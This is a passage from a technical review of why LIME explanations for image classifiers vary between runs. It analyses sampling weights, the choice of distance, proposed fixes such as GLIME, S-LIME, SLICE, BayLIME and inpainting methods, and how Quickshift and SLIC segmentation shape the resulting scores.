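Xplique, an explanation library from DEEL-AI, draws 150 samples by default instead of 1,000. With that many samples, the standard error in the table for a picture with 60 segments and $s=0.2$ is 0.043, nearly three times the average score in the worked example.

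### GLIME's account of the instability

In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) instead attribute LIME's instability to the samples' weights. They argue that nearly all the weights are so small that the classifier's outputs barely affect the regression. The ridge penalty then dominates and pushes every score towards zero, so LIME ends up ranking scores that are all close to zero.

Their weight for a sample with $h$ hidden segments is

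$$\pi = e^{-h/\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the bandwidth, set at LIME's default of 0.25. Hiding a single segment reduces the weight from 1 to $e^{-16}$, about $10^{-7}$. Hiding half of 20 segments reduces it to $e^{-160}$, or about $10^{-70}$. Fair coins almost never produce a picture with enough segments showing to escape this. With 20 segments, the chance of hiding at most one is about 1 in 50,000.

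The proposed remedy is to build the weights into the sampling. The weight is a product of one factor per hidden segment, so drawing fair coins and then weighting has the same effect, in the long run, as tossing biased coins and counting every sample equally. The probability of showing a segment becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\sigma^2}} .$$

Tan and colleagues call this version GLIME-Binomial, and prove that it has the same limit as LIME once the penalty is negligible or rescaled to match. They also derive a sufficient number of samples for each method. Leaving out constant factors, these are

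$$\begin{aligned}
\text{LIME:}\quad & \epsilon^{-2}\,d^{9}\,2^{8d}\,e^{8/\sigma^2}\log(4d/\eta),\\
\text{GLIME-Binomial:}\quad & \epsilon^{-2}\,d^{5}\,e^{4/\sigma^2}\log(4d/\eta).
\end{aligned}$$

They conclude from the gap between the two bounds that GLIME-Binomial converges exponentially faster. The bounds alone don't show this, because each gives a sufficient number of samples, and fewer might also be enough. For 20 segments, the factor $2^{8d}$ is about $10^{48}$, although there are only about a million different samples to draw. At the default bandwidth, GLIME-Binomial's bound also contains $e^{64}$, the same factor that made Garreau and Mardaoui's bound unusable.

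Tan and colleagues took 100 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class, and explained the predictions of two networks, ResNet18 and a small Swin Transformer. They ran each method with ten random seeds and kept the superpixels fixed, so only the sampling could make the runs disagree. They measured agreement with the top-20 Jaccard index. At a bandwidth of 0.25, LIME reached only about 0.4 with more than 2,000 samples, so two runs shared roughly 11 of their top 20 segments. In one example, it stayed below 0.4 even with 16,384 samples. GLIME-Binomial gave stable results with 200 to 400 samples.

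An index of 0.4 is very poor, because two top-20 lists drawn at random would score about 0.2 on average with 60 segments and about 0.33 with 40. LIME's $R^2$ was also close to zero, so its surrogate predicted nearly the same probability for every sample.

Tan and colleagues then removed the suspected causes one at a time. Dropping the weights made LIME much more stable at small bandwidths, while dropping the penalty helped only a little, which suggests that the penalty is a minor part of the problem. Shrinking every score by the same factor makes the scores tiny but doesn't change their order, and the Jaccard index depends only on order.

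The order of the scores is unreliable because one or two samples dominate the regression. In a run of 1,000 samples with 20 segments, the least altered picture apart from the original typically hides about three segments, which gives it a weight of around $10^{-21}$. Hiding one more segment makes the weight nine million times smaller. The regression therefore effectively compares the original with one other picture, and that picture changes with the random seed.

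### Which distance LIME uses

The weights are tiny because Tan and colleagues measure the distance between on/off vectors with the Euclidean distance, which is $\sqrt h$ for a sample with $h$ hidden segments. It grows as LIME hides more segments, up to 4.5 for an image with 20 segments and 7.7 for one with 60. A bandwidth of 0.25 is reasonable for the cosine distance, which depends only on the fraction of segments hidden and never exceeds 1.

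The LIME package uses cosine distance by default. Tan and colleagues set the metric to "l2", the Euclidean distance, citing the original LIME paper's recommendation for images. They kept the bandwidth at 0.25, the default that goes with cosine distance.

The package also takes a square root when it computes the weight, which the formula in *GLIME* leaves out. Here are the results for a picture with 20 segments:

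| Segments hidden | Cosine, 0.25 (package default) | Euclidean, 0.25 (GLIME's formula) | Euclidean, 0.25 (with the package's square root) | Euclidean, 5 (GLIME's formula) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0003 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 10⁻³⁵ | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 10⁻⁷⁰ | 10⁻³⁵ | 0.67 |
| 15 | 0.14 | 10⁻¹⁰⁴ | 10⁻⁵² | 0.55 |

The square root makes no practical difference to the diagnosis, because weights of $10^{-35}$ and $10^{-70}$ are both negligible. The effective sample size depends strongly on the choice of distance. With the default cosine distance, 1,000 samples of a 20-segment picture have an effective sample size of about 890. With the Euclidean distance and the same bandwidth, it is about 1, because the unaltered picture holds practically all the weight.

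Tan and colleagues found a real failure, but it comes from one combination of settings. It affects anyone who follows the 2016 paper's advice on distance and leaves the bandwidth at its default. It doesn't affect users who keep all the package's defaults, so the instability they see needs another explanation, and the standard error is the obvious candidate.

Ansari, in *ULIME*, a thesis at Queen's University, reached a compatible result by comparing three kinds of weights on several datasets and models. An unnormalised distance gave poor explanations, while the package's normalised distance and equal weights for all samples gave good ones of comparable quality. Ansari therefore proposed dropping the weights. DEEL-AI sets the bandwidth to 45 in its documentation for Xplique, which does use the Euclidean distance by default, and warns that a badly scaled bandwidth will push all the similarities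 close to zero.

### The weights also change the limit

Changing the distance does more than alter the noise. It also gives LIME a different limit explanation. With the Euclidean distance and a bandwidth of 0.25, each further hidden segment makes a sample millions of times lighter, so in the limit only the original and the pictures with a single hidden segment matter. The limit score of a segment is then just the drop in probability when LIME hides that segment alone. For the dog example:

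| Weighting | Head | Body | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Cosine, 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Euclidean, 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

All three are legitimate descriptions of the classifier. The Euclidean version is the most local and doesn't require random sampling. For 60 segments, it takes 61 runs of the classifier, one for the original and one for each segment.

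GLIME-Binomial's stability at the small bandwidth is questionable because, according to its formula, it hides any given segment only about once in nine million samples. In a run of 400 samples with 60 segments, the chance that it hides any segment is about 0.3%. Nearly every run would consist of 400 copies of the original photograph, from which a regression could not determine which segment matters. All the segments would tie, and the software would break the tie in the same way for every seed, so the runs would agree perfectly.

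The published figures don't quite match that account either. Runs made up of identical copies would agree completely from the start, but GLIME-Binomial's Jaccard index at this bandwidth rises from 0.952 with 128 samples to 0.998 with 1,024. The experiment may not have sampled exactly as the formula prescribes. In any case, high agreement after a few hundred samples can't show that the method has reached a limit that depends on events this rare.

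### What the same experiments suggest about default LIME

The tests at a bandwidth of 5 are much closer to LIME's default behaviour. With 40 segments, half of them hidden, the Euclidean weight is 0.45, compared with 0.50 for the cosine default. Tan and colleagues found that LIME performed about equally well at this bandwidth with its weights, without them, and without the penalty, so neither of the suspected causes was doing much harm.

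GLIME-Binomial at this bandwidth hides each segment with probability 0.49 and weights all samples equally, so it is almost the same procedure as default LIME. With 128 samples, its top-20 Jaccard index was 0.493, meaning that two runs shared about 13 of their top 20 segments. With 1,024 samples, the index was 0.661, or about 16 shared segments. These results are probably the paper's best indication of how stable LIME is as most people use it. Both are clearly better than 0.4 but still far from complete agreement.

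Sampling error of the expected size would produce this kind of result. Neighbouring scores around twentieth place in a ranking of 40 or 60 segments often differ by less than 0.01, so an error of 0.013 easily moves segments in and out of the list. Building the weights into the sampling can't help much, because with the cosine default and 60 segments it would recover at most the 4% of samples that unequal weights waste.

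Another version, GLIME-Gauss, was much more stable, with an index of 0.910 at the same bandwidth and 1,024 samples. It adds random noise to the picture instead of hiding segments, so it also needs nothing to replace hidden pixels. But its scores measure how the output responds to small changes in the pixels rather than to hidden segments, so its stability doesn't make the estimate of LIME's own limit more precise.

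Tan and colleagues also ran two tests in which ten participants each rated the explanations from 1 to 5. For correct predictions, participants rated how well an explanation matched their intuition, and GLIME averaged 3.37 and LIME 2.96. For wrong predictions, they rated how much an explanation helped them understand the mistake, and GLIME averaged 3.42 and LIME 2.33. If LIME ran with the Euclidean distance and a bandwidth of 0.25 here too, the participants were comparing GLIME with a nearly random ranking, and a fair test would have to repeat the comparison with LIME's default cosine distance.

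## Changes to the sampling and what they gain

The standard error of a score is about $2s/\sqrt n$, so LIME's runs can be made to agree better by drawing more samples or by altering the picture in ways that a linear surrogate can fit more easily, which lowers $s$. Researchers have tried both, and some have removed the randomness altogether or pulled the scores towards values chosen in advance. None of these methods changes the segments.

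### More samples, chosen by a rule

*S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) proposes using a statistical test to decide how many samples are enough. Its version of LIME picks features one at a time with the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero. At each step, it adds the feature that correlates best with the part of the output the surrogate hasn't yet explained. When two candidates are close, random sampling can change which one is picked first. In a demonstration with three features whose true weights were 1, 0.75 and 0.7, about 20% of runs with 1,000 samples put the second and third in the wrong order.

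S-LIME checks each choice before accepting it. If $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ are the correlations of the two leading candidates, and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance of the difference between their contributions from a single sample, the leader enters only if

$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2 > Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2}{n}},$$

where $Z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. The 2 appears because the test asks whether a fresh set of samples would give the same order, and both sets contain errors. If the gap is too small and reaches only $Z_p$ on the same scale, the algorithm estimates that $n(Z_\alpha/Z_p)^2$ samples would have been enough, draws that many and starts again.

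The gain depends on how unstable the explanations were to begin with. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, the average Jaccard index for the top five features rose from 0.80 to 0.84, with a cap of 10,000 samples. For a sepsis prediction network with 600 features (25 measurements at each of 24 time points), the index rose from 0.34 to 0.99, with a cap of 100,000 samples. Both results are averages over 50 cases with 20 runs each.

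Zhou and colleagues didn't test S-LIME on images, but the same rule is easy to apply to image scores. Taking the difference between two scores multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt2$, and comparing two runs multiplies it by $\sqrt2$ again, so a gap $g$ between two segments passes the test when

$$n > \left(\frac{1.645\times4s}{g}\right)^2 .$$

With $s=0.2$, a gap of 0.02 needs about 4,300 samples and a gap of 0.005 needs about 69,000. Default LIME took 4.4 seconds per image in *Inpainting Insights*, so 69,000 samples would take about five minutes on the same hardware. That is a lot of computing to settle an order few people would care about. An exact tie would never pass the test, so S-LIME needs a cap on the number of samples.

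### Samples spread over every amount of hiding

The more segments there are, the closer each sample comes to hiding half of them. With 50 segments, about 95% of samples hide between 36% and 64% of the segments. With 200, the range narrows to 43% to 57%.

Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, found that this can make the classifier's output vary little between samples. For a photograph that ResNet-50 classified as a hyena with 99.46% probability, the outputs with 50 segments varied enough to show which regions mattered. With 100, 150 and 200 segments, the outputs bunched together and the segments' scores became small and nearly uniform. Outputs can also bunch at high probabilities. When a photograph of an indigo bunting was cut into 84 segments, filling the hidden segments with mean colours left most samples with a high probability,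 while filling them with black spread the probabilities over the whole range.

Their remedy is to draw a new number $q$ between 0 and 1 for each sample and show every segment with probability $q$. All counts of visible segments, from none to all $d$, then become equally likely. To compensate for the change, they multiply the weight of a sample with $v$ visible segments by

$$\frac{(d+1)\binom dv}{2^d}.$$

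They tested this on 150 ImageNet photographs with each of the four segment counts, using ten runs of 1,000 samples each. The outputs covered much more of the possible range, and the surrogate's $R^2$ was higher on average. The scores also varied more relative to their mean, and the researchers took this as a sign of a less confused explanation.

The correction cancels what the stratified sampling added. With 60 segments, it multiplies the weight of a picture that hides only six of them by about $3\times10^{-9}$, so that picture hardly affects the fit. As the number of samples grows, the corrected explanation converges to the same one as default LIME's. The weights are also so unequal that most of the samples are wasted. For 60 segments, 1,000 stratified samples are equivalent to only about 230 ordinary ones, which roughly doubles the standard error. For 200 segments, they are equivalent to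 about 125, fewer than the surrogate's 201 unknowns.

This casts doubt on two of the reported improvements. Noise makes scores differ more from one another, and $R^2$ tends to rise when there are few effective samples for each unknown. Rashid and colleagues didn't measure whether repeated runs agreed, so their experiment doesn't show whether the method made LIME more or less stable. Leaving out the correction would give lightly altered pictures real influence, much as in the sampling scheme of the 2016 LIME paper. It would also change the limit explanation. Rashid and colleagues mention a version with equal weight for every count, but didn't test it.

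### Less randomness, or none

DLIME, a method by Zafar and Khan for tabular data, replaces the random samples with real training examples. According to *MindfulLIME* (Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar, 2025), it sorts the training data into clusters and uses a nearest-neighbour search to choose the examples for the surrogate. The same case therefore always gets the same explanation. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) object in *OptiLIME* that the surrogate may fit badly where few training examples are nearby. A more basic problem with photographs is that a segment of one picture has no counterpart in another, so other photographs can't show what happens when that segment disappears.

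MindfulLIME removes the randomness from image explanations by choosing which segments to hide according to a fixed procedure:

1. It hides each segment on its own and runs the classifier. If the probability stays above a threshold, it keeps the sample. Otherwise it discards the sample and never hides that segment again.
2. It extends each kept sample by hiding a neighbouring segment as well, and applies the same threshold.
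3. It repeats the second step to a chosen depth, then fits the surrogate to the samples it has kept.

Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar tested MindfulLIME on 200 chest X-rays, with ten runs each and three segmentation algorithms. It was 100% stable in every setting, while LIME wasn't, even with 4,000 samples. As with a fixed seed, perfect agreement between runs doesn't show whether the explanations are right. MindfulLIME's highlighted regions were also closer than LIME's to the areas radiologists had marked. That is more informative, though a classifier can rely on something no radiologist would mark.

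The threshold is a serious weakness. It is meant to exclude unnatural pictures, but a low probability may just mean that the procedure has hidden something important. In the dog example with a threshold of 0.45, hiding the head gives a probability of 0.20, so MindfulLIME discards that sample and keeps the head visible from then on. Hiding the body gives 0.60, hiding the background gives 0.80 and hiding both gives 0.50, so it keeps those three samples. Because the head is visible in all of them, the regression has no information about it, and the ridge penalty sets its score to zero even though it is the most important segment. How often this happens on X-rays will depend on the thresholds, which ranged from 0.16 for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) to 0.79 for pneumothorax (air around the lung).

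The running time grows quickly with the number of segments. For pictures with 49 segments on average, the shallowest version took 14.5 seconds with 173 samples, while LIME took 11.6 seconds with 1,000. For pictures with 158 segments, the shallowest version took 69.4 seconds and LIME took 13.8. The deepest version needed 17,836 samples for the pictures with 158 segments and took 29 minutes.

### Prior knowledge

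BayLIME steadies the scores by combining the samples with a prior, a value for each segment that the user supplies beforehand. In simplified form, for a single segment,

$$\beta = w\,\beta_{\text{prior}}+(1-w)\,\beta_{\text{samples}} .$$

Only the second term varies between runs, so the prior multiplies the sampling error by $1-w$. With $w=0.5$, a standard error of 0.013 falls to about 0.006. But if the segment's limit score is 0.30 and its prior is 0.10, the runs cluster around 0.20. Drawing more samples shrinks $w$, which removes both this bias and the extra stability. The ridge penalty in ordinary LIME is the special case where every prior is zero.

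Zhao and colleagues report that BayLIME made repeated explanations more consistent, reduced the effect of the kernel settings and improved fidelity. How far those gains carry over to another problem depends on where the prior comes from. Bora and colleagues took the priors for their own comparison from Grad-CAM, which uses a network's internal layers. A user who does the same can no longer treat the classifier as a black box, and the runs will agree partly because they share the same Grad-CAM prior.

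### A tuned kernel width

On tabular data, Visani and colleagues found that a wider kernel made explanations more stable but lowered the surrogate's $R^2$. A wider kernel gives more samples substantial weight, but the linear surrogate then has to fit a curved function over a larger region.

OptiLIME lets the user choose the $R^2$ and then looks for the widest kernel that still reaches it. If the target is $\tilde R^2$ and a kernel of width $k$ achieves $R^2(k)$, the search maximises

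$$\ell(k)=\begin{cases}R^2(k) & \text{if } R^2(k)\le\tilde R^2,\\ 2\tilde R^2-R^2(k) & \text{if } R^2(k)>\tilde R^2.\end{cases}$$

This function peaks where $R^2$ equals the target. Because $R^2$ varies between runs, OptiLIME uses Bayesian optimisation, a search method suited to noisy functions. The main test used a model of mortality risk built on 79 features from 14,407 people. With a target of 0.9, explaining the model's predictions for two people took 123 and 147 seconds on a laptop. One explanation needed a narrower kernel and was less stable. OptiLIME shows the user how much stability is lost at a given level of fidelity, but it doesn't remove the instability.

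The trade-off works less well for images. Tabular LIME draws some points very close to the case it is explaining, and a narrow kernel can pick them out, but image LIME draws almost no close samples. For a picture with 60 segments, narrowing the cosine bandwidth from 0.25 to 0.1 cuts the effective sample size from about 960 to 380 out of 1,000. The samples that still count hide an average of 43% of the picture, so the neighbourhood is hardly more local.

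### SLICE: blur first, then remove

SLICE, by Bora and colleagues, is one of the few methods designed for images from the start. It changes both the replacement and the set of segments that receive scores:

1. It blurs hidden segments instead of blanking them out. For each picture and network, it chooses the strength of blur at which the surrogate has the highest adjusted $R^2$, a version of $R^2$ that allows for the number of segments.
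2. It draws random samples as usual, then creates 10,000 new datasets by drawing from those samples with replacement. This technique, called the bootstrap, needs no further runs of the classifier. A ridge regression on each dataset gives 10,000 values for every segment's score.
3. It computes the sign-flip entropy of each segment from a smoothed distribution of those values and removes every segment whose entropy is above zero.
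4. It repeats the bootstrap on the remaining segments until no more unstable ones turn up or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

The tests used InceptionV3 and ResNet50 on 50 images from each of two datasets, Oxford-IIIT Pets and Pascal VOC 2007, with 20 runs per image. The measure of consistency multiplies the average rank-biased overlap by one minus the average sign-flip entropy, so 1 is perfect. Bora and colleagues also ran SLICE with only the blur and with only the removal of segments. These are the median amounts by which the full method beat each alternative:

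| Dataset and network | LIME | BayLIME | Blur alone | Removal alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, InceptionV3 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Pets, ResNet50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| VOC, InceptionV3 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| VOC, ResNet50 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

The gains over LIME are very large on a scale from 0 to 1, and most of them come from the blur. With ResNet50, removing segments added almost nothing to the blur's effect. BayLIME was closer to SLICE than LIME was in three of the four rows, but further from it for InceptionV3 on VOC.

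Blur works so well because it keeps the standard error small. In the illustration, the blur had a standard deviation of at most 1 pixel and a window of 5 by 5 pixels, which barely alters a photograph. When the changes are that small, a classifier's response is usually close to a sum of separate effects, so the surrogate fits it well and $s$ is small compared with the scores.

But unlike a LIME score, a SLICE score measures how much the probability changes when a segment loses some sharpness but keeps its colours and outline. Even heavy blur leaves a lot of information that a classifier can use. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) blurred 2,000 entire photographs with a radius of 10 pixels, and the average probability of the correct class was still 0.32.

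The comparison also favours SLICE in some ways. The LIME baseline set hidden pixels to zero, although the package uses mean colours by default. Rank-biased overlap penalises LIME heavily for near-ties at the top of the ranking. SLICE also beat LIME on a version of the deletion and insertion tests, but those tests blurred the segments just as SLICE does, and the median advantage was between 0.001 and 0.01 in probability. With InceptionV3, SLICE took 89 seconds per explanation and LIME took 19.

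### Does dropping unstable segments remove noise?

If a segment's limit score is 0.002, hardly anyone needs to know its sign, and leaving the segment out makes the explanation easier to read.

The rule is very strict, though. With a standard error of 0.013, a segment needs a score of nearly 0.05 before fewer than one in 10,000 refits changes its sign. Suppose the snow behind a wolf has a score of 0.03, twice the average in the earlier example with 60 segments. About 99% of the refits would give the snow a positive score, but SLICE would remove it because the other 1% would make it negative. The user would see no mark on the snow and no sign that its score was uncertain, and might wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores it.

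Removing a segment can also change the scores of the others. Bora and colleagues write that SLICE stops altering a removed segment in later rounds, so the segment stays visible. In the dog example with equal weights, keeping the body visible raises the head's score from 0.60 to 0.70, because the bonus for showing both parts now depends on the head alone. Their pseudocode instead deletes the segment's column from the existing data. The segment then still appears and disappears in the samples, and its effect adds noise to the other scores.

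SLICE could show the range of a doubtful segment's score instead of leaving the segment blank, which would be more honest and would help users judge the segment. The 10,000 refits it already computes would put the snow's score between roughly 0.005 and 0.055 with 95% confidence, and drawing more samples would narrow that range.

### Realistic replacements

A grey or single-coloured patch looks like nothing in a classifier's training data. An inpainter, a network that fills a gap with plausible content, seems an obvious improvement. LIME-G, by Agarwal and Nguyen, uses an inpainter called DeepFill in place of grey. They made maps with five random seeds for each of 1,000 images from ImageNet and from Places365, a collection of scenes, using 500 samples per map. The average Spearman correlation between seeds was higher for LIME-G in every case:

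| Images and number of segments | LIME with grey | LIME-G |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 50 | 0.573 | 0.667 |
| ImageNet, 150 | 0.155 | 0.379 |
| Places365, 50 | 0.594 | 0.722 |
| Places365, 150 | 0.201 | 0.511 |

*Inpainting Insights* found the opposite in July 2026. Its new method, LILI, uses a more recent inpainter called LaMa and can widen each hidden area by a few pixels so that no edges of the object remain. The table lists the Kendall's W scores and the Fréchet inception distance, which uses a neural network to measure how far a set of pictures is from real photographs. Lower distances mean more realistic pictures.

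| Method | Mean Kendall's W | Distance from real photographs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, mean colours | 0.889 | 30.5 | 4.4 |
| LILI | 0.852 | 6.7 | 12.4 |
| LIME-G | 0.723 | 56.5 | 9.0 |

LILI's pictures were by far the most realistic, but plain LIME was slightly more stable, so greater realism evidently doesn't guarantee greater stability. LIME-G came last in both realism and stability, because DeepFill's pictures were further from real photographs than flat patches of colour were.

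*Inpainting Insights* offers two hypotheses for this. Default LIME always fills a given segment with the same colour, while what an inpainter fills in depends on which other segments are missing. Widening the hidden areas also makes them overlap, so hiding one segment alters part of its neighbours. Both would create interactions between segments, which a linear surrogate can't fit.

Suppose an object covers two segments, A and B. Filling one segment with its mean colour erases that half of the object. An inpainter can rebuild the missing half from the other, so it removes the object only when both segments are missing.

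| Visible | Probability with mean colours | Probability with inpainting |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A only | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| B only | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With equal weights, A and B each score 0.40 in both columns. The surrogate fits the mean-colour column perfectly, so $s$ is zero and the runs agree. It is off by 0.20 on every value in the inpainting column, which gives a standard error of 0.013 with 1,000 samples. Inpainting may well show more accurately what happens when the object is gone, but its runs agree less.

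Agarwal and Nguyen's findings suggest why LIME-G did better in 2019. They found that grey patches often pushed the probability close to zero regardless of which segments they covered. In a set of 100,000 grey samples, about 20% received one of three labels (jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood, a kind of mushroom). Because the probability of the correct class varied so little, the scores depended heavily on which samples LIME happened to draw. Inpainted samples often kept a high probability until an important feature, such as a dog's eye, disappeared. LIME-G did worse than LIME mostly on birds and medium-sized objects. In the examples they show, the probability for LIME-G's samples stayed high whatever was missing.

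Rashid and colleagues described the same flattening, at the bottom of the range with grey and at the top with inpainting. Explanations are most stable when the replacement makes the output vary and lets the segments act separately, and the best replacement differs from picture to picture. The LIME baseline also changed between the two studies, from grey and 500 samples in 2019 to mean colours and 1,000 samples in 2026. The 2019 test compared whole maps, while the 2026 test compared only the ten strongest segments. The 2026 version of LIME-G also widened the hidden areas by 5 pixels, which the original didn't do. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, but the grey patches are a likely reason for LIME's poor results in 2019.

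### What the segments still decide

Even a perfect sampling method would give an exact answer only for the chosen set of segments. On the chest X-rays, the three segmentation algorithms produced an average of 49, 66 and 158 segments per picture, so an average segment from the coarsest covered about three times the area of one from the finest. MindfulLIME was completely stable with each algorithm. A hospital that switched algorithms could get a different highlighted region for the same X-ray, even though repeated runs with either algorithm would give identical results.

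Changing what replaces the hidden segments can affect how much the explanation depends on the segmentation. Agarwal and Nguyen also compared maps with 50 and 150 segments for each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. By two of their three measures, LIME-G's two maps agreed about three times as well as LIME's. But LIME's 150-segment maps had a correlation of only 0.155 with each other when only the seed changed, so much of the disagreement between 50 and 150 segments may have been sampling noise. A fair comparison would first draw enough samples that maps made with the same segments agree across seeds.

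## How the choice of segments changes the explanation

With unlimited samples, LIME would return its limit explanation exactly, but that limit depends on the segments, so dividing the same image differently changes it. Most users let an algorithm choose the segments, usually Quickshift or SLIC.

### Quickshift

Quickshift treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, two for its position and three for its colour. It first converts the colours to CIELAB, a scale on which equal distances look about equally different to the eye. Garreau (2022), in *How to scale hyperparameters for quickshift image segmentation*, describes the version in scikit-image, the Python library that LIME uses for segmentation. It has three steps:

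1. It gives every pixel a density, which is high if many nearby pixels have a similar colour. For a pixel $u$ with position $p_u$ and colour $c_u$, the density is
$$P_u=\sum_v \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|p_u-p_v\|^2+\|c_u-c_v\|^2}{2h^2}\right),$$
where $h$ is the kernel size and the sum covers a square window reaching $3h$ pixels in each direction.
2. It links each pixel to the nearest pixel in the window with a higher density, counting both position and colour in the distance.
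3. It removes every link longer than a maximum distance. Pixels that are still connected form a segment.

Each segment therefore has one peak, a pixel with no denser pixel within reach, and all its other pixels lead up to that peak.

The user chooses three main settings. The effects and the library's defaults below come from pydocs' *quickshift*, and the last column comes from LIME's code.

| Setting | Effect of a higher value | scikit-image default | LIME default |
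|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel size | Fewer segments | 5 | 4 |
| Maximum distance | Fewer segments | 10 | 200 |
| Ratio | Colour counts for more, position for less | 1 | 0.2 |

LIME's maximum distance of 200 has no effect on an ordinary photograph. With a kernel size of 4, a link can reach at most 12 pixels across and 12 down, or about 17 diagonally. The ratio of 0.2 reduces colour differences to a fifth, so even pure green and pure blue are about 52 apart. Combining the pixel and colour distances, no link can be longer than about 55, so step 3 never removes one.

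The number of segments depends on the picture and, Garreau notes, cannot be known in advance. As a rule of thumb, it is inversely proportional to the square of the kernel size. Going from LIME's kernel size of 4 to the library's 5 would reduce 60 segments to about 38. Garreau and Mardaoui reduced the kernel size to 1 for the tiny 32-by-32 pictures in CIFAR-10.

Quickshift also cuts up areas with nothing to separate. In Garreau's example, it divided a fairly uniform part of a photograph into 56 segments at the library's default settings. This happens because only noise makes one pixel denser than another in a flat area. With LIME's settings, the window is 25 by 25 pixels, so each pixel in such an area has a 1 in 625 chance of being the densest in its window and becoming a peak. A blank picture of 299 by 299 pixels would get more than 100 segments, while real photographs of that size averaged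 about 60.

### SLIC

SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) lets the user request a number of segments. It places that many centres on a regular grid and assigns each pixel to the closest centre nearby. Then it moves each centre to the average position and colour of its pixels, and repeats both steps, typically about ten times. If the picture has $N$ pixels and the user asks for $d$ segments, the distance between a pixel and a centre is

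$$D=\sqrt{\Delta_c^2+m^2\left(\frac{\Delta_p}{S}\right)^2},\qquad S=\sqrt{N/d}.$$

Here $\Delta_c$ is the difference in colour, $\Delta_p$ the distance in pixels and $S$ the spacing of the grid. The compactness $m$ sets how much position counts relative to colour. Segments are roughly square when $m$ is high and become irregular as they follow the colours when it is low.

Compactness can decide which object a pixel is grouped with. In a 299-by-299 picture with 50 segments, the centres start about 42 pixels apart. A pixel might lie 15 pixels from centre A and 27 from centre B, match B's colour exactly, and differ from A's by 8 units.

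| Compactness | Distance to A | Distance to B | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 6.4 | B |
| 30 | 13.4 | 19.3 | A |

Both values are in common use. The default in scikit-image is 10, while Agarwal and Nguyen's code, excerpted in Snyk's *How to use the lime.wrappers.scikit_image.SegmentationAlgorithm function in lime*, uses 30 and blurs the picture before dividing it into segments. The R version of lime also takes the number of segments, the weight of position against colour, and the number of iterations as settings.

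### Whether the segments change from run to run

SLIC starts from a fixed grid, so the same picture and settings always give the same segments. Quickshift's only random element is the noise it adds to every pixel's density, with a standard deviation of 0.00001. This noise breaks ties when step 2 compares the densities of two pixels.

The LIME package draws a segmentation seed for each explanation, which is meant to control this noise. In version 0.2.0.1, fixing the explainer's random state makes the sequence of seeds repeatable, but the explainer still draws a new seed for each explanation.

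Whether that seed reaches Quickshift depends on the version of scikit-image. LIME passes it as `random_seed`, through code that discards any argument Quickshift doesn't accept. According to the scikit-image release notes (2023), version 0.21 replaced `random_seed` and several similar names with `rng`. From that version on, LIME drops the seed without a warning, and Quickshift uses its default seed, 42, every time.

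So the default segments can differ between runs with scikit-image versions before 0.21, but should be identical with 0.21 or later. This conclusion comes from reading the code, and readers can check it by comparing the segments from two runs. Users who supply their own segmentation function avoid the problem with any version, because LIME doesn't pass that function a seed.

Even on an older installation, the seed should rarely matter for photographs. If one pixel differs from a uniform background by a single grey level, its density changes by over a thousand times the tie-breaking noise. The seed determines the borders only where neighbouring pixels are exactly equal, as in black bars, overexposed skies, the background of an MNIST digit or the white of a computer-generated page. With LIME's default replacement, hiding such a segment doesn't change the picture, so its exact borders have little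 effect on the scores. With black or grey replacement, a different seed could change the explanation noticeably.

### A shape cut across several segments

The explanation still depends on the segments, regardless of the seed or samples. Garreau and Mardaoui show this with a classifier simple enough to analyze exactly. It returns 1 if every pixel in a fixed set, the shape, is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the picture contains the shape, and LIME replaces hidden segments with black.

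If the shape lies across $p$ segments, the classifier returns 1 only when all $p$ are visible. With a fair coin for each, that happens with probability $1/2^p$. If segment $j$ is one of the $p$ and is known to be visible, only the other $p-1$ coins matter, and the probability is $1/2^{p-1}$. The large-bandwidth formula for the limit explanation then gives

$$\beta_j=2\big(\mathbb E[f(x)\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb E[f(x)]\big)=2\left(\frac{1}{2^{p-1}}-\frac{1}{2^{p}}\right)=\frac{1}{2^{p-1}} .$$

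For a segment that contains no part of the shape, the two averages are equal and the score is 0.

| Segments containing part of the shape | Average output with one of them shown | Overall average output | Score of each | Sum of the scores | Surrogate's $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.27 |

Garreau and Mardaoui describe the importance as evenly divided among the segments that contain the shape. These segments do get equal scores, but with three or more of them, the scores add up to less than 1. With eight, each would get 0.008, for a total of 0.06. A user who divides the image into smaller segments to see more detail can therefore make the shape's importance harder to see in the explanation.

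LIME's default weights hardly change these values. For a picture with 60 segments, they raise the score for two segments from 0.50 to about 0.51, and the score for four segments from 0.125 to about 0.14. Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME five times on an MNIST digit with 1,000 samples and the default penalty, and the scores were close to the predicted ones.

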